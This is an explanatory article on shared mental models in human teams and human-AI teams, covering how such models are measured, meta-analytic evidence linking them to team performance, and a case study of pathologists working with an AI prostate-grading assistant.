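# Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams

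## What a shared mental model is and how it is measured

Team members have a shared mental model when they understand their task and one another similarly enough for each to anticipate what the others will do and need. Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse proposed the idea in 1993 to study how to train teams. Psychologists have since used it to explain how flight crews and military units coordinate when nobody has time to talk. More recently, researchers have applied it to human-AI teams, in which at least one person and one AI system depend on each other's work to complete a task.

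*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) uses the word "team" because the members of such a group depend on one another. A soldier relies on a gun, a helmet or a map, but none of these is a teammate. The report rejects the assumption that a person and an AI system in one team have equal abilities, responsibilities or authority. Ben Shneiderman, whose objections the report discusses, prefers terms such as "supertool" because "team" may lead users to expect from software what they would expect from a colleague.

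In most human-AI teams, the human learns about the AI but the AI doesn't learn about the human. A doctor who works with a diagnostic program, for example, learns over time which cases it gets wrong, while the program usually learns nothing about the doctor. To judge whether this is a defect, we need to know what a shared mental model does for a team and how to tell whether two members have one.

### Mental models and situation awareness

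The idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people think by running a small working model of the world in their heads. An engineer designing a bridge translates the real structure into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to new symbols, and translates the result back into a structure that will carry a train. The engineer can do this without building a series of bridges to see which collapse. Craik compared this with Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers. It combines oscillations of various frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the tide does, though the machine looks nothing like the sea. A model in this sense works like the original only in the respects that matter at the time, and Craik expected every model to break down somewhere because it differs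 from what it imitates.

Philip Johnson-Laird's book *Mental Models* (1983) developed the suggestion into a theory of reasoning. In his account, people who read a description or look at a scene build a mental model of the possibility it presents. They reject a conclusion when they find a possibility in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false.

Researchers who study how people work with machines use the term more loosely, to mean a person's lasting, simplified understanding of how something works, which the person uses to explain it and predict what it will do. Because it is simplified, this understanding is often partly wrong. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, repeats the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's example that people press the clear key on a calculator many more times than they need to. The habit works every time,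 so nothing prompts them to revise their faulty understanding of the calculator. Mental models change slowly with experience, and inaccurate ones are hard to correct.

Situation awareness is knowledge of what is happening now and what will happen next. Mica Endsley, who proposed the concept, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting how they will develop. A mental model stays in long-term memory whatever the person is doing, and situation awareness arises when the person applies that model to what they see and hear at a given moment. The two are easily confused because people also use mental models to explain and predict.

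Understanding a system is different from knowing its current state. Pilots, for example, can understand what an autopilot does without knowing that it is off. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas describe the Eastern Airlines flight that crashed in the Florida Everglades in December 1972. Its crew was preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged.

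A team can also share situation awareness. The National Academies, citing Endsley and Jones, define this as the degree to which members have the same awareness of the things that more than one of them needs to know.

### Four models, or two

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse observed that team members work both on the task and on coordinating with each other, and that the two require different knowledge. They proposed that a member may hold up to four mental models. *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023) lists the contents of each. A hospital team trying to restart a patient's heart would use all four.

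| Model | What it covers | Example from a resuscitation team |
|---|---|---|
| Task model | Procedures, strategies, likely scenarios and contingencies, constraints of the surroundings | What to try if the first shock fails |
| Equipment model | How the equipment works, how to operate it, its limits and likely failures | How long the defibrillator takes to charge |
| Team model | Teammates' knowledge, skills, habits, preferences and attitudes | The junior doctor rarely speaks up unasked |
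| Team interaction model | Roles, who depends on whom, sources of information, channels and patterns of communication | Who leads, and who calls out the time |

Later work often combines the four models into two. The task model is a member's understanding of the goal, procedures, equipment and likely outcomes. The team model is the member's understanding of teammates' knowledge, habits, roles and ways of communicating. Two models are easier to handle than four, but the team model combines knowledge of roles with knowledge of individual teammates, and a member can have one without the other. A doctor who fills in for a single shift, for example, knows what a team leader does and who reports to whom, but knows nothing about the habits of the particular leader in the room. Mohammed, Hamilton and colleagues, in *Time for temporal team mental models*, add "when" to the "what" and "how" of earlier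 work, because members also need to agree about timing.

In 1990 Judith Orasanu, who studied airline crews at NASA, gave a definition that combines some of these divisions. According to Walsh and Feigh, she defined a shared mental model as a shared perception of goals and actions, which members reach through effective communication, together with "an understanding of their fellow team members' goals and likely methods". The phrase "likely methods" covers both procedures, which the four-model scheme puts under the task, and personal habits, which it puts under the team.

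People who share a goal may still use different methods to reach it. Two intensive-care doctors may both want a patient off the ventilator by the weekend. If one lowers the machine's support a little each day, and the other leaves it unchanged and tests once a day whether the patient can breathe unaided, each will find the other's orders puzzling. A nurse who knows the method without the goal can carry out the steps but cannot judge when to depart from them.

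In *Team Cognition in the Cockpit*, Orasanu and Fischer (1992) restated the 1990 idea in terms closer to situation awareness. Professional crews already share much background knowledge about their systems, procedures and roles, yet fatal accidents happen. Orasanu and Fischer inferred that a crew in trouble also needs a shared model of the immediate problem, which covers what the problem is, what the cues mean, which solutions the crew might try and what it expects of each member. Both versions include goals and methods, but the 1990 version could describe what colleagues have known about each other for years, while the 1992 version describes a model that a crew builds on the spot by talking.

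Language researchers use the term "common ground" for what people in a conversation take each other to know and accept. People establish it by stating their views, checking that they have understood one another, and accepting or rejecting what they hear.

### How similar knowledge saves talk

Suppose an artery starts to bleed during an operation, and the surgeon and the anaesthetist coordinate their response almost without speaking. They can do this because they have similar models of the task. Both expect the patient's blood pressure to drop and the surgeon to be busy until he has clamped the artery. The anaesthetist therefore sends for blood before anyone asks. The surgeon expects her to do this, so he keeps his attention on the artery instead of giving orders.

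In Stout and colleagues' general account of this mechanism, team members use common knowledge to form accurate expectations of their own and each other's performance, so they need much less explicit planning. The benefit is greatest when conditions change fast. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) place medical and military action teams at one end of a spectrum, because their members do closely interdependent work under time pressure and have to synchronise it. Teams of software designers and management consultants are at the other end, and a consultant who has misread a colleague can usually stop and ask.

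The mechanism does not require members to know all the same things. Teams exist partly because no single person can master the whole job. Stout and colleagues give the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who operates the radar. The pilot probably does not need to understand the radar in detail, but he should know when its scope does not show crucial flight information, so that he can give it to the officer. More generally, they suggest that members should know what information their colleagues need from them and when to pass it on. They offered this as informed speculation, because no experiment had yet established which knowledge team members must share.

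They were more specific about the kind of knowledge. Following a 1992 review by Converse and Kahler, they separated declarative knowledge (facts, rules and relationships), procedural knowledge (the steps of an activity and their order) and strategic knowledge (the ability to apply the other two as events unfold). A crew that shares only facts and procedures has a general idea of what each member needs. If its members also share strategic knowledge, they recognise which plan a pattern of cues calls for and know who on board has the expertise to carry it out.

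A team can use transactive memory for knowledge that its members do not share. Transactive memory is the division of knowledge among a group's members, together with their knowledge of who knows what. It lets the whole team benefit from what one member knows, provided that whoever needs it knows whom to ask.

### Finding out what people know

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. Elicitation is the process of getting one into a form that others can examine, and it produces a researcher's model of the person's mental model. Norman distinguished the system itself from the engineer's model of it, the user's mental model of it, and the researcher's model of that mental model, and each of these models can introduce mistakes.

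In theory, members' expectations are what help a team, so most researchers try to measure those rather than the underlying representation. Blickensderfer, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, for instance, examine a measure of "shared expectations" in *Assessing team shared knowledge*. The simplest tool is a questionnaire with a fixed set of questions, such as "What is the maximum acceptable speed of the vehicle?" or "Does team member B know about the change of plan?" The answers are easy to score and compare, but they cover only what the researcher thought to ask.

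A concept map gives people somewhat more freedom. Each team member lays out the main concepts of the work and draws the links between them, and the researcher compares the map with a teammate's or an expert's.

Relatedness ratings are a less direct way to get a similar picture. Each team member rates how closely related each pair of concepts is, so ten concepts require 45 ratings. A program then turns the ratings into a network. Pathfinder, a common choice, drops the direct link between two concepts if a chain of closer links already connects them. An anaesthetist may link a fall in blood pressure mainly to the depth of anaesthesia, while the surgeon links it mainly to bleeding. Their networks will differ at that point even if both can recite the same protocol. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000) used such ratings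 with pairs of students who flew missions in a combat simulator, and calculated separately how far their task models and team models had converged.

These techniques all depend on what people can and will report about their own thinking. Researchers can instead observe people, by filming the work or recording each keystroke and eye movement, and infer what they expected from what they do. But the same behaviour has many possible causes. An anaesthetist who fails to send for blood may not have foreseen the bleeding, or she may have foreseen it and been too busy or too tired to act.

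Most studies question team members individually and combine their answers. Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who did much of the early work on measuring team knowledge, has argued for questioning the whole team together, so that its answers reflect the personalities and leadership that affect its work. *Comparing and validating measures of team knowledge* reports relatedness ratings collected both individually and from the team as a group. Few other researchers have adopted this approach, according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*.

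The same review identifies several weaknesses in this research. Asking people about their mental model can change it. For example, someone asked how trustworthy an AI system is may become more suspicious of it. Many questions also indirectly measure situation awareness. If a researcher asks a pilot and a copilot what air traffic control will tell them next, their answers depend on their knowledge of procedure, but also on how attentive they are that day and whether their equipment is working. In some experiments, researchers assume a shared mental model without measuring it. In a 1999 study, Bolstad and Endsley treated a shared display as a shared task model, and reading a teammate's job description as a shared team model.

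Even careful studies are hard to combine because they use such different techniques. *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability* (2010) compared three of them (networks, priority rankings and ratings of importance) to see how far they measure the same thing. A finding that teams with similar models did better therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers obtained the models.

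### Similarity, accuracy and knowledge of roles

After collecting the answers, researchers first measure similarity, which is how closely members' models agree with each other, and accuracy, which is how closely the models agree with the facts or with an expert.

The surgeon and the anaesthetist answer the same ten true/false questions about an operation. The anaesthetist gets only the last two wrong, and the surgeon gets only the last four wrong. They agree on questions 1 to 6, where both are right, and disagree on 7 and 8, where only the anaesthetist is right. They also agree on 9 and 10, where both are wrong, because a true/false question has only one wrong answer.

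- Similarity: (6 + 2) / 10 = 0.8
- Mean accuracy: (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7

So two of the eight agreements are shared mistakes. If the operation depended on question 9, the pair would work together smoothly but do the wrong thing.

Mean accuracy and similarity do not determine each other. Had the surgeon gone wrong on questions 1 to 4 instead, mean accuracy would still be 0.7, but the pair would agree only on questions 5 to 8, and similarity would drop to 0.4. In this less similar pair, however, at least one person knows the right answer to every question, while in the original pair nobody knows the answer to 9 or 10. Knowledge distribution measures this difference as the share of items that at least one member has right, which is 1.0 for the less similar pair and 0.8 for the original one. Similarity scores also need a baseline, because two people who tossed a coin for every answer would, on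 average, agree on half of them.

Simple averages do not reflect who needs to know what. *Measuring Team Knowledge* (2000), by Cooke, Salas and others, addresses this problem and remains the usual starting point for measures that allow for specialisation. Heterogeneous accuracy is how well members score on questions about their own roles, and inter-positional accuracy is how well they score on questions about the other members' roles. Suppose questions 1 to 5 concern the surgeon's work and questions 6 to 10 the anaesthetist's. The surgeon scores 5 out of 5 on his own role and 1 out of 5 on hers, while the anaesthetist scores 3 out of 5 on her own role and 5 out of 5 on his. The pair's accuracy is 0.8 on their own roles and 0.6 on each other's. The overall mean of 0.7 does not show that the surgeon knows very little about his colleague's work.

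Tests of this kind are older than the theory. In 1952, Hemphill and Rush gave B-29 bomber crews a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven crewmates. *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training* (Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and Kiekel, 2000) measured what team members knew about each other's positions after cross-training, in which people learn their teammates' jobs. It scored knowledge of the task and of teamwork separately.

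Perceived mutual understanding measures what team members believe about their agreement, not whether they are right. The surgeon and the anaesthetist might each guess that they would give the same answer to all ten questions. They would be wrong about two, and might not find out, because people who are sure they agree have little reason to check.

Accuracy is difficult to measure because someone has to decide what the right answers are. In a 2010 analysis of the concept, Catholijn Jonker and colleagues distinguish accuracy against an ideal model of the system from accuracy against a trained expert. An ideal model may be hard to work out. An expert is easier to find, but a team that scores well against one may only have learned the expert's errors.

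Jonker and colleagues also leave accuracy out of their definition of a shared mental model, because accuracy can be assessed without comparing teammates. When DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled earlier studies, they similarly excluded those that had not compared members' models with each other. Saner et al. (2009), who write about shared situation awareness, argue that the measure should include both similarity and accuracy. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since nobody denies that accuracy matters to a team. How much it matters depends on what teammates need to agree about. People passing in a corridor only need to choose the same side, and left would work as well as right. A drug dose, however, also has to be correct. If the surgeon and the anaesthetist disagree about the dose, one of them will probably look it up, but if both accept a wrong figure, the patient may be given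 that dose without anyone checking it.

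## The evidence that human teams depend on shared mental models

Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas worked with military teams and noticed that expert teams could often coordinate without communicating. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, traces research on team mental models to this observation. Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed shared mental models as the explanation in a 1990 conference paper, three years before their chapter with Converse. At a US Navy training centre in Orlando, Stout and colleagues then worked on how to train crews to develop shared mental models.

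A crew may be quiet for reasons other than a shared mental model. Its members may have drilled one routine so often that nobody needs to anticipate anything, or nobody may have noticed the problem. Researchers therefore had to measure members' models separately from their behaviour, then check whether teams with more similar models did better.

### Students in simulators and soldiers in the jungle

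*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* reports a flight-simulator experiment with 56 pairs of students. Pairs with similar task models or similar team models later showed better team process, which covers what members do together, such as coordinating, cooperating and communicating. Pairs with better process also performed better. Process fully mediated the link between similar models and performance, meaning that similar models had no measurable connection with performance apart from better teamwork. The theory predicts this, because knowing what a partner will do helps only if it changes how the two act together.

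Mathieu and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2005. Similar task models were again associated with better teamwork and performance, but similar team models were not. Students who have just met may not have time to develop expectations of each other or act on them.

*Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) tested the idea on 71 infantry teams in the Singapore Army, each with seven or eight soldiers who lived and trained together. The army had assigned recruits to teams at random and gave every team the same training. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each soldier rated how closely the two statements in a pair were related, for 91 pairs about tasks and equipment and then 91 pairs about teamwork. One of the teamwork statements was "Team members trust each other". Three weeks later, trained assessors rated how efficiently and how well the teams worked during a day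 on a jungle circuit, with tasks such as securing a road junction, laying an ambush and evacuating casualties.

The soldiers' models overlapped much less than the phrase "shared mental model" suggests. Average similarity was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two members of a typical team had about a fifth of the links in their networks in common. Still, teams with slightly more similar models tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.29 for task models and 0.21 for team models. Lim and Klein also measured the models' accuracy against the ratings of three army captains, and accuracy correlated with performance at 0.42 for task models and 0.23 for team models.

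These figures do not show that accuracy matters more than similarity. The teams came from three battalions with different commanders, trainers and assessors, and battalion alone accounted for 29% of the variation in performance. When Lim and Klein held battalion constant, the similarity of task models became a stronger predictor than their accuracy, and the two together accounted for a further 19% of the variation. The evidence for team models was weaker. Their similarity and accuracy together accounted for a further 10%, and similarity alone just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although Lim and Klein count it as support.

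Other studies disagree about whether accurate models predict better performance. *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation to novel environments* (Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu, 2000) found that teams with more accurate models performed better, but Webber and colleagues (2000) found no significant relationship. In a 2005 experiment, Mathieu and colleagues judged the quality of students' models by comparing them with those of several experts, who did not all think alike. Quality alone did not predict performance, but pairs did best when they shared high-quality team models. Lim and Klein expected a similar combined effect but did not find one. Teams in their study whose members had similar models also tended to have accurate ones, and the two are hard to separate with only 71 teams.

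### Pooling the studies

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus published two meta-analyses in 2010, each combining the results of many studies and giving more weight to the larger ones. The narrower one, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, covers only how similar team members' mental models are. Of the 225 candidate studies they found, 23 reported enough information to use. Across 19 samples with 1,363 teams, the correlation between similarity and performance was 0.29. It was 0.33 after they corrected for measurement error, which makes relationships look weaker than they are.

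A correlation of 0.33 means that similarity in mental models accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance. If both similarity and performance follow a bell curve, about 61 of every 100 teams with above-average similarity will also perform above average, compared with 39 of every 100 other teams. If similarity made no difference, both figures would be 50. Similar models therefore give a team a modest advantage.

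The broader meta-analysis covers 65 studies and 3,738 teams, and includes research on transactive memory. The corrected correlation with performance was 0.38 for all kinds of team cognition combined and 0.30 for similarity alone, but the results for similarity varied a great deal between settings. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that 80% of the true correlations for similarity lie between 0.05 and 0.54, so similarity hardly matters in some kinds of team.

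They also tested whether team cognition helps explain performance beyond cohesion and team process. Those two factors together explained 11.6% of the variation, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. The estimate is somewhat indirect because some of the correlations behind it came from other meta-analyses of different teams. It also covers all team cognition, including transactive memory, not only shared mental models.

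The pooled results support the usual view that shared models matter most when nobody has time to talk, but only for teamwork, not for performance. Similar or accurate models correlated with teamwork at 0.33 in action teams, such as military and sports teams, and at only 0.15 in teams that mainly make decisions. For performance, the correlation was 0.25 in action teams, 0.40 in decision-making teams and 0.52 in project teams. The project-team figure comes from only three studies, with 100 teams in total. The other two are based on more data, and their order is the reverse of what DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted. Perhaps action teams more often lose for reasons that coordination cannot fix, such as a stronger opponent.

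Transactive memory initially seemed more valuable than similar or accurate mental models. In the 2010 data, it correlated with performance at 0.44, compared with 0.32 for similar or accurate models. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis with newer studies in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*. Transactive memory was still more closely related to process, but similar or accurate models were now more closely related to performance, so any ranking of the two is provisional.

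A later meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler et al., 2021), suggests why results differ so much between teams. It found that team cognition matters most for performance when a team has little else to support it. The team's membership, leadership, structure or technology can partly substitute for team cognition. For example, a crew whose leader gives clear orders may need less common understanding than one whose members have to work out for themselves what to do.

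### How teams build shared models

Cross-training is one way to build shared mental models. A tank driver who has spent a day in the gunner's seat knows when the gunner needs the tank to hold still and doesn't have to wait for a request. Marks and colleagues studied the method in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (2002), using relatedness ratings to measure how much members' models overlapped. Lim and Klein list the paper among those that found benefits from shared models.

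Briefings work more quickly. Before a mission or an operation, the leader explains the goal, the priorities and what to do if something goes wrong, so everyone starts from the same account. When members plan together, they produce that account themselves, and disagreements come out while there is still time to settle them. The results of the broader 2010 meta-analysis are consistent with this. Team cognition correlated more strongly with planning and similar preparation (0.43) than with what teams did while carrying out the task (0.29), though the first figure comes from only four studies.

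In a debriefing afterwards, members compare what each expected with what happened. This can correct a model that a briefing left wrong. A gunner who thought the driver was ignoring him may learn that the driver could not hear him. Lecture slides by Salas list "team self-correction training" alongside cross-training and training in coordination, leadership and adaptation.

Hospitals use several of these methods, but research on clinical teams has often not measured how similar members' models are. *Operationalizing interprofessional collaborative practice* (Kakati, Christiansen and Reed, 2026) analysed 43 articles on how health professionals work together and identified a shared mental model as one of the preconditions for this collaboration, along with trust, communication and clear roles. Its main practical example is the structured bedside round, which works better when hierarchy does not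 stop people from speaking. Among those articles, Gausvik (2015) found that structured nursing communication in acute-care teams improved perceptions of teamwork, safety and understanding of the care plan. Gilfoyle (2017) found that simulation-based training improved the teamwork and clinical performance of children's resuscitation teams.

Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that similar mental models produced the improvement. Two nurses may each feel they understand the care plan but understand it differently. A resuscitation team may improve after a simulation because its members practised chest compressions.

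For years, few people tested whether any of these methods changed the models themselves. *Process mapping and shared cognition*, a chapter on how teams reach a shared understanding of a problem, describes a field with plenty of theory but far fewer methods for developing shared models. The evidence that team training helps in general is stronger. Delise and colleagues (2010) pooled 21 studies and found that training improved members' knowledge, attitudes, skills and teamwork.

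### Do similar models cause good performance?

Most of the evidence so far is correlational, so good teamwork may produce similar mental models rather than result from them. Teams that work together smoothly have more chance to learn each other's habits. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus accept that both happen, and quote a summary by Kozlowski and Ilgen: "Process begets structure, which in turn guides process." Measuring a team only once cannot show how much each direction contributes.

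Measuring mental models before performance helps establish which affects the other. The soldiers in Lim and Klein's study completed their ratings three weeks before the jungle assessment, so their success in it cannot have influenced their answers. But they had already trained together for ten weeks. A team that did well in training may have developed similar models as a result, and then done well again in the assessment.

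Some other quality, such as learning speed, could also produce both similar, accurate models and better performance. Quick learners would probably pick up the army's way of doing things sooner, so their models would match, and they would probably also be better at laying an ambush. The army assigned recruits to teams at random, so teams did not start out as groups of friends or volunteers. With only seven or eight members each, however, some teams would still have had more quick learners than others by chance.

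The correlation also depends on how researchers measure performance. In the broader meta-analysis, similar or accurate models correlated at 0.42 with performance when someone rated it, but at only 0.26 with objective measures such as the number of targets destroyed. An assessor who sees a team working smoothly may give it a high mark for that reason alone. But objective scores depend partly on luck, which would weaken any correlation, so the true figure may lie in between.

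To separate cause from effect, researchers need to change the models. Marks and colleagues came close to doing this in a simple simulation, with undergraduates forming 79 three-person tank platoons. They varied whether teams were trained in how to interact, what briefing the leader gave, and whether the battlefield was familiar or new. They measured each student's model by asking what sequence of actions every member of the platoon should ideally perform. Training and briefings both affected the models, and teams with better models communicated and performed better.

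This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers decided which teams got the training, but they did not assign the models directly. Training may also have raised the students' confidence, and a briefing tells people what to do whether or not it makes their models alike. The experiment shows that training and briefings can change members' models, but the evidence that those models affect performance is still correlational.

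The causal account is more plausible because mental models and communication predicted performance more strongly on an unfamiliar battlefield than on a familiar one. A platoon can repeat what worked before in a familiar situation, but in a new one each member has to predict what the others will do, which a shared model is supposed to make easier. Able teams may also cope better with surprises, however, so this result does not establish causation.

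Unpublished null results are unlikely to explain the pooled result. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found 19 samples and calculated that it would take 106 missing studies with no effect to bring the correlation between similarity and performance down to 0.05. Overall, shared models probably help teams perform, and training can build them, but nobody has measured how much of the correlation is causal.

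### Construct or metaphor

Richard Klimoski and Susan Mohammed raised a more basic doubt in the title of a 1994 paper, *Team Mental Model: Construct or Metaphor?* A team has no mind in which to keep a model. If "shared mental model" is only a vivid name for good coordination, it cannot explain that coordination. To count as a scientific construct, a shared mental model must be something researchers can measure separately from coordination and then use to predict coordination.

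Part of the answer is that a shared model does not require a group mind, because individuals hold the models and sharedness describes how similar those models are. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compare it with the strength of a workplace's climate, which depends on how much employees agree in their view of the workplace. The studies above also meet the second requirement to some extent, since researchers elicited the models separately and found that they predicted performance.

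It is harder to tell whether different methods measure the same thing. When DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus grouped the studies in their narrower meta-analysis by how researchers had elicited the mental models, the results differed between groups. The correlations in the table are corrected for measurement error, and the number of samples is in brackets.

| Method | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
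|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |

Teams whose members had more similar mental models performed better, whichever method researchers used to measure similarity. Similarity was associated with better teamwork only when the method captured how people organise their knowledge, as relatedness ratings and concept maps do. Questionnaires record what people know or believe, but not how they connect ideas. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that the organisation of knowledge predicts how a team works together, while both organisation and content predict how well it performs. They warn against finer comparisons because each rests on few studies.

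The questionnaire results don't fit the theory well. If similar models improve performance by improving teamwork, as the flight-simulator experiment suggested, a measure that predicts performance should also predict teamwork. Questionnaires predicted performance best of the three measures but did not predict teamwork. They may only measure how well members know the job, which helps a team even if they don't anticipate one another. Five samples may also be too few to draw a conclusion from, since their results ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive.

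Klimoski and Mohammed asked whether shared mental models are more than a metaphor. Later measurement work shows that they are, because researchers can measure them and use them to predict how teams perform. But the term covers at least two things, agreement about facts and a common way of organising them. Only the second has a demonstrated link with the smooth, quiet coordination that Cannon-Bowers and Salas set out to explain.

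## The medical case: what doctors learn about an AI and what it does not learn about them

The members of crews, platoons and surgical teams can all learn about one another. The situation was different when researchers at Google built an AI assistant for pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. The assistant helps to grade prostate cancer and is a deep neural network, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples. For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai, Samantha Winter, Lauren Wilcox and others at Google asked pathologists what they would want to know about such an assistant before working with it.

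To grade a prostate cancer, a pathologist judges how far its glands have lost their normal shape, gives each pattern a number from 3 to 5, and combines two of the numbers. A cancer graded 3+3 is in grade group 1, the mildest, and one graded 3+4 is in grade group 2. Doctors often only monitor a group 1 cancer, but they are more likely to treat a group 2 cancer with surgery or radiotherapy. The boundary between the two groups is hard to judge, and pathologists often disagree about it.

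### What pathologists wanted to know

Cai's team interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them the network's predictions. The pathologists wanted to know much more than the reasons behind each prediction. At the outset, they asked about the network's known strengths and limitations, its point of view, and what its developers had optimised it for.

The network's "point of view" here means the grading standards it learned and the objective its developers set. It was trained on slides labelled by particular doctors, so it reproduces their standards and may lean towards milder or more severe grades. The objective also affects its errors. A network tuned to miss as few tumours as possible will raise more false alarms than one tuned to avoid false alarms.

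The pathologists compared all this with what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion. They know the colleague's medical perspective and standards, and how well these fit their own way of diagnosing. For example, if a colleague rarely calls a cancer 3+4, they take notice when he does.

The interviews show what pathologists said they wanted, but not whether having it would improve their diagnoses. The comparison with a colleague is also incomplete, because a colleague knows something about the pathologist, while the study looked only at what the pathologist needs to know about the assistant.

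In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) describe their attempt to supply this information. They made onboarding slides to teach 20 pathologists about an AI assistant before they worked with it. The slides described the training data, the doctors who had labelled it, the information the network takes in, and its strengths and weaknesses compared with those of general pathologists. The pathologists then spent eight weeks grading biopsies with and without the assistant, and received a short summary every week.

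Pathologists could not use performance figures alone to decide when to follow the assistant, partly because they did not know which kinds of case they themselves tended to get wrong. The developers therefore compared the assistant with pathologists working unaided and found that it was especially good at telling grade group 1 from grade group 2, where pathologists tend to grade too high. So the slides advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if it was group 1.

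The slides also included a warning about mistakes that no pathologist would make. The network might mark half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, because it had learned to associate visual patterns with labels and had no information about how cells grow.

Seventeen pathologists completed a survey at the end, and nine of them mentioned the rule. Those nine graded 71% of cases correctly without the assistant and 78% with it. The other eight graded 69% correctly without it and 72% with it. The difference between the groups' unassisted scores could easily be chance. Cai and colleagues compared the groups only after the study and do not claim that the rule caused the larger gain among the nine. Those pathologists may have paid more attention to the assistant, which would have made them both more accurate and more likely to remember the rule.

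While preparing the slides, the developers also learned that pathologists minded a missed tumour far more than a false alarm, because they could check a false alarm but nothing would draw their attention to a tumour the network had missed. The developers adjusted the network accordingly and gave it more examples of tissue that pathologists find hard to classify. The assistant therefore reflected something about its users, but this was built in beforehand and concerned pathologists in general. The developers describe no way for it to learn about the individual pathologist using it.

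### Onboarding in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals now introduce AI systems on a much larger scale, though these are often easier to supervise than a diagnostic system. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, introduced an AI scribe from March 2025. The scribe records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Clinicians had to attend training before they could use it, and the vendor held live online sessions three times a day. Of 6,130 eligible clinicians, 5,748 attended, and 4,826 of them then used the scribe at least once.

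Several vendor employees co-wrote the article, which reports attendance, use and satisfaction but not whether the sessions covered the mistakes that the scribe tends to make. The article also describes information going the other way. Clinicians sent in more than 900 enquiries during the rollout, and one of the most common requests was for a custom template for recording a physical examination. A template contains one doctor's preference about how notes should look, which is more than the prostate assistant had about any of its users, although the doctor has to ask for the template.

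Doctors who use AI to predict or diagnose disease still want much the same information as the pathologists did in 2019. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in late 2024. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the training data came from, so they could judge whether their own patient was similar. They also wanted accuracy figures relevant to treatment decisions and specific warnings about when not to use a system. The interviewees looked at three existing formats for documenting AI models and found none sufficient.

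Knowing what a system is for can matter as much as knowing how accurate it is. Mingels and colleagues give the example of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. Using it to help choose a patient's initial treatment led to inadequate recommendations. Some AI experts wanted software to block uses like this. The clinicians were divided, and one said that a doctor should decide whether an age limit applies, because some 72-year-old patients are in better condition than their age suggests.

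The American health research agency AHRQ describes a wider change among clinicians, from making decisions to reviewing an AI's output, often with little insight into how the AI reached its conclusion. Onboarding is meant to prepare them for this reviewing role.

### One biopsy, two partners

Suppose a pathologist is examining a biopsy in which most of the cancer is pattern 3. A few glands seem to have fused, which would make them pattern 4, so she is inclined to grade the cancer 3+4. But separate glands can look fused if the blade cut through them at an angle, and in that case the right grade is 3+3. She takes the slide to a colleague.

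A pathologist shows her colleague a prostate biopsy slide. He knows that she tends to grade high when unsure and only brings him a slide when the patient's treatment depends on it. When she mentions that the patient hopes to avoid surgery, he understands that she wants to know whether the evidence for Gleason pattern 4 is strong enough to act on. She knows that he is slow to call pattern 4, so if he called it here she would be almost certain. He says 3+3 and points out that the glands look fused only along one edge. She had thought of that and has already ordered deeper cuts from the same piece of tissue, which he was about to suggest.

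In *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020), a study of another AI tool for pathology, a participant said that other pathologists might have different thresholds for calling a piece of evidence positive. Colleagues who know each other's thresholds can allow for the difference.

Now suppose the colleague is away and she reads the slide with the prostate assistant. It marks the whole cancer as pattern 3. She remembers the rule from the onboarding, looks again at the doubtful glands, and settles on 3+3. The onboarding has worked, and the patient gets the same grade as before. But the assistant would have marked the slide the same way for a pathologist who tends to grade too low, or for one who had no doubts.

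The table sets out what each partner knows, using the four models that Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed.

| Model | What she knows about the AI | What the AI has about her | What her colleague knows about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | It grades the tissue on the slide, and its developers tuned it to avoid missing tumours | Nothing about this case, though its training data include tissue that pathologists in general find hard | She needs to know whether the evidence would justify treatment |
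| Equipment | It takes in only the image, and sometimes highlights damaged tissue by mistake | Nothing | She has ordered deeper cuts |
| Team | It agrees well with specialists and is good at telling group 1 from group 2 | Nothing | She grades high when unsure |
| Team interaction | She should look again if she is unsure and it says group 1, and the final grade is hers | Nothing | She wants his reasons as well as his grade |

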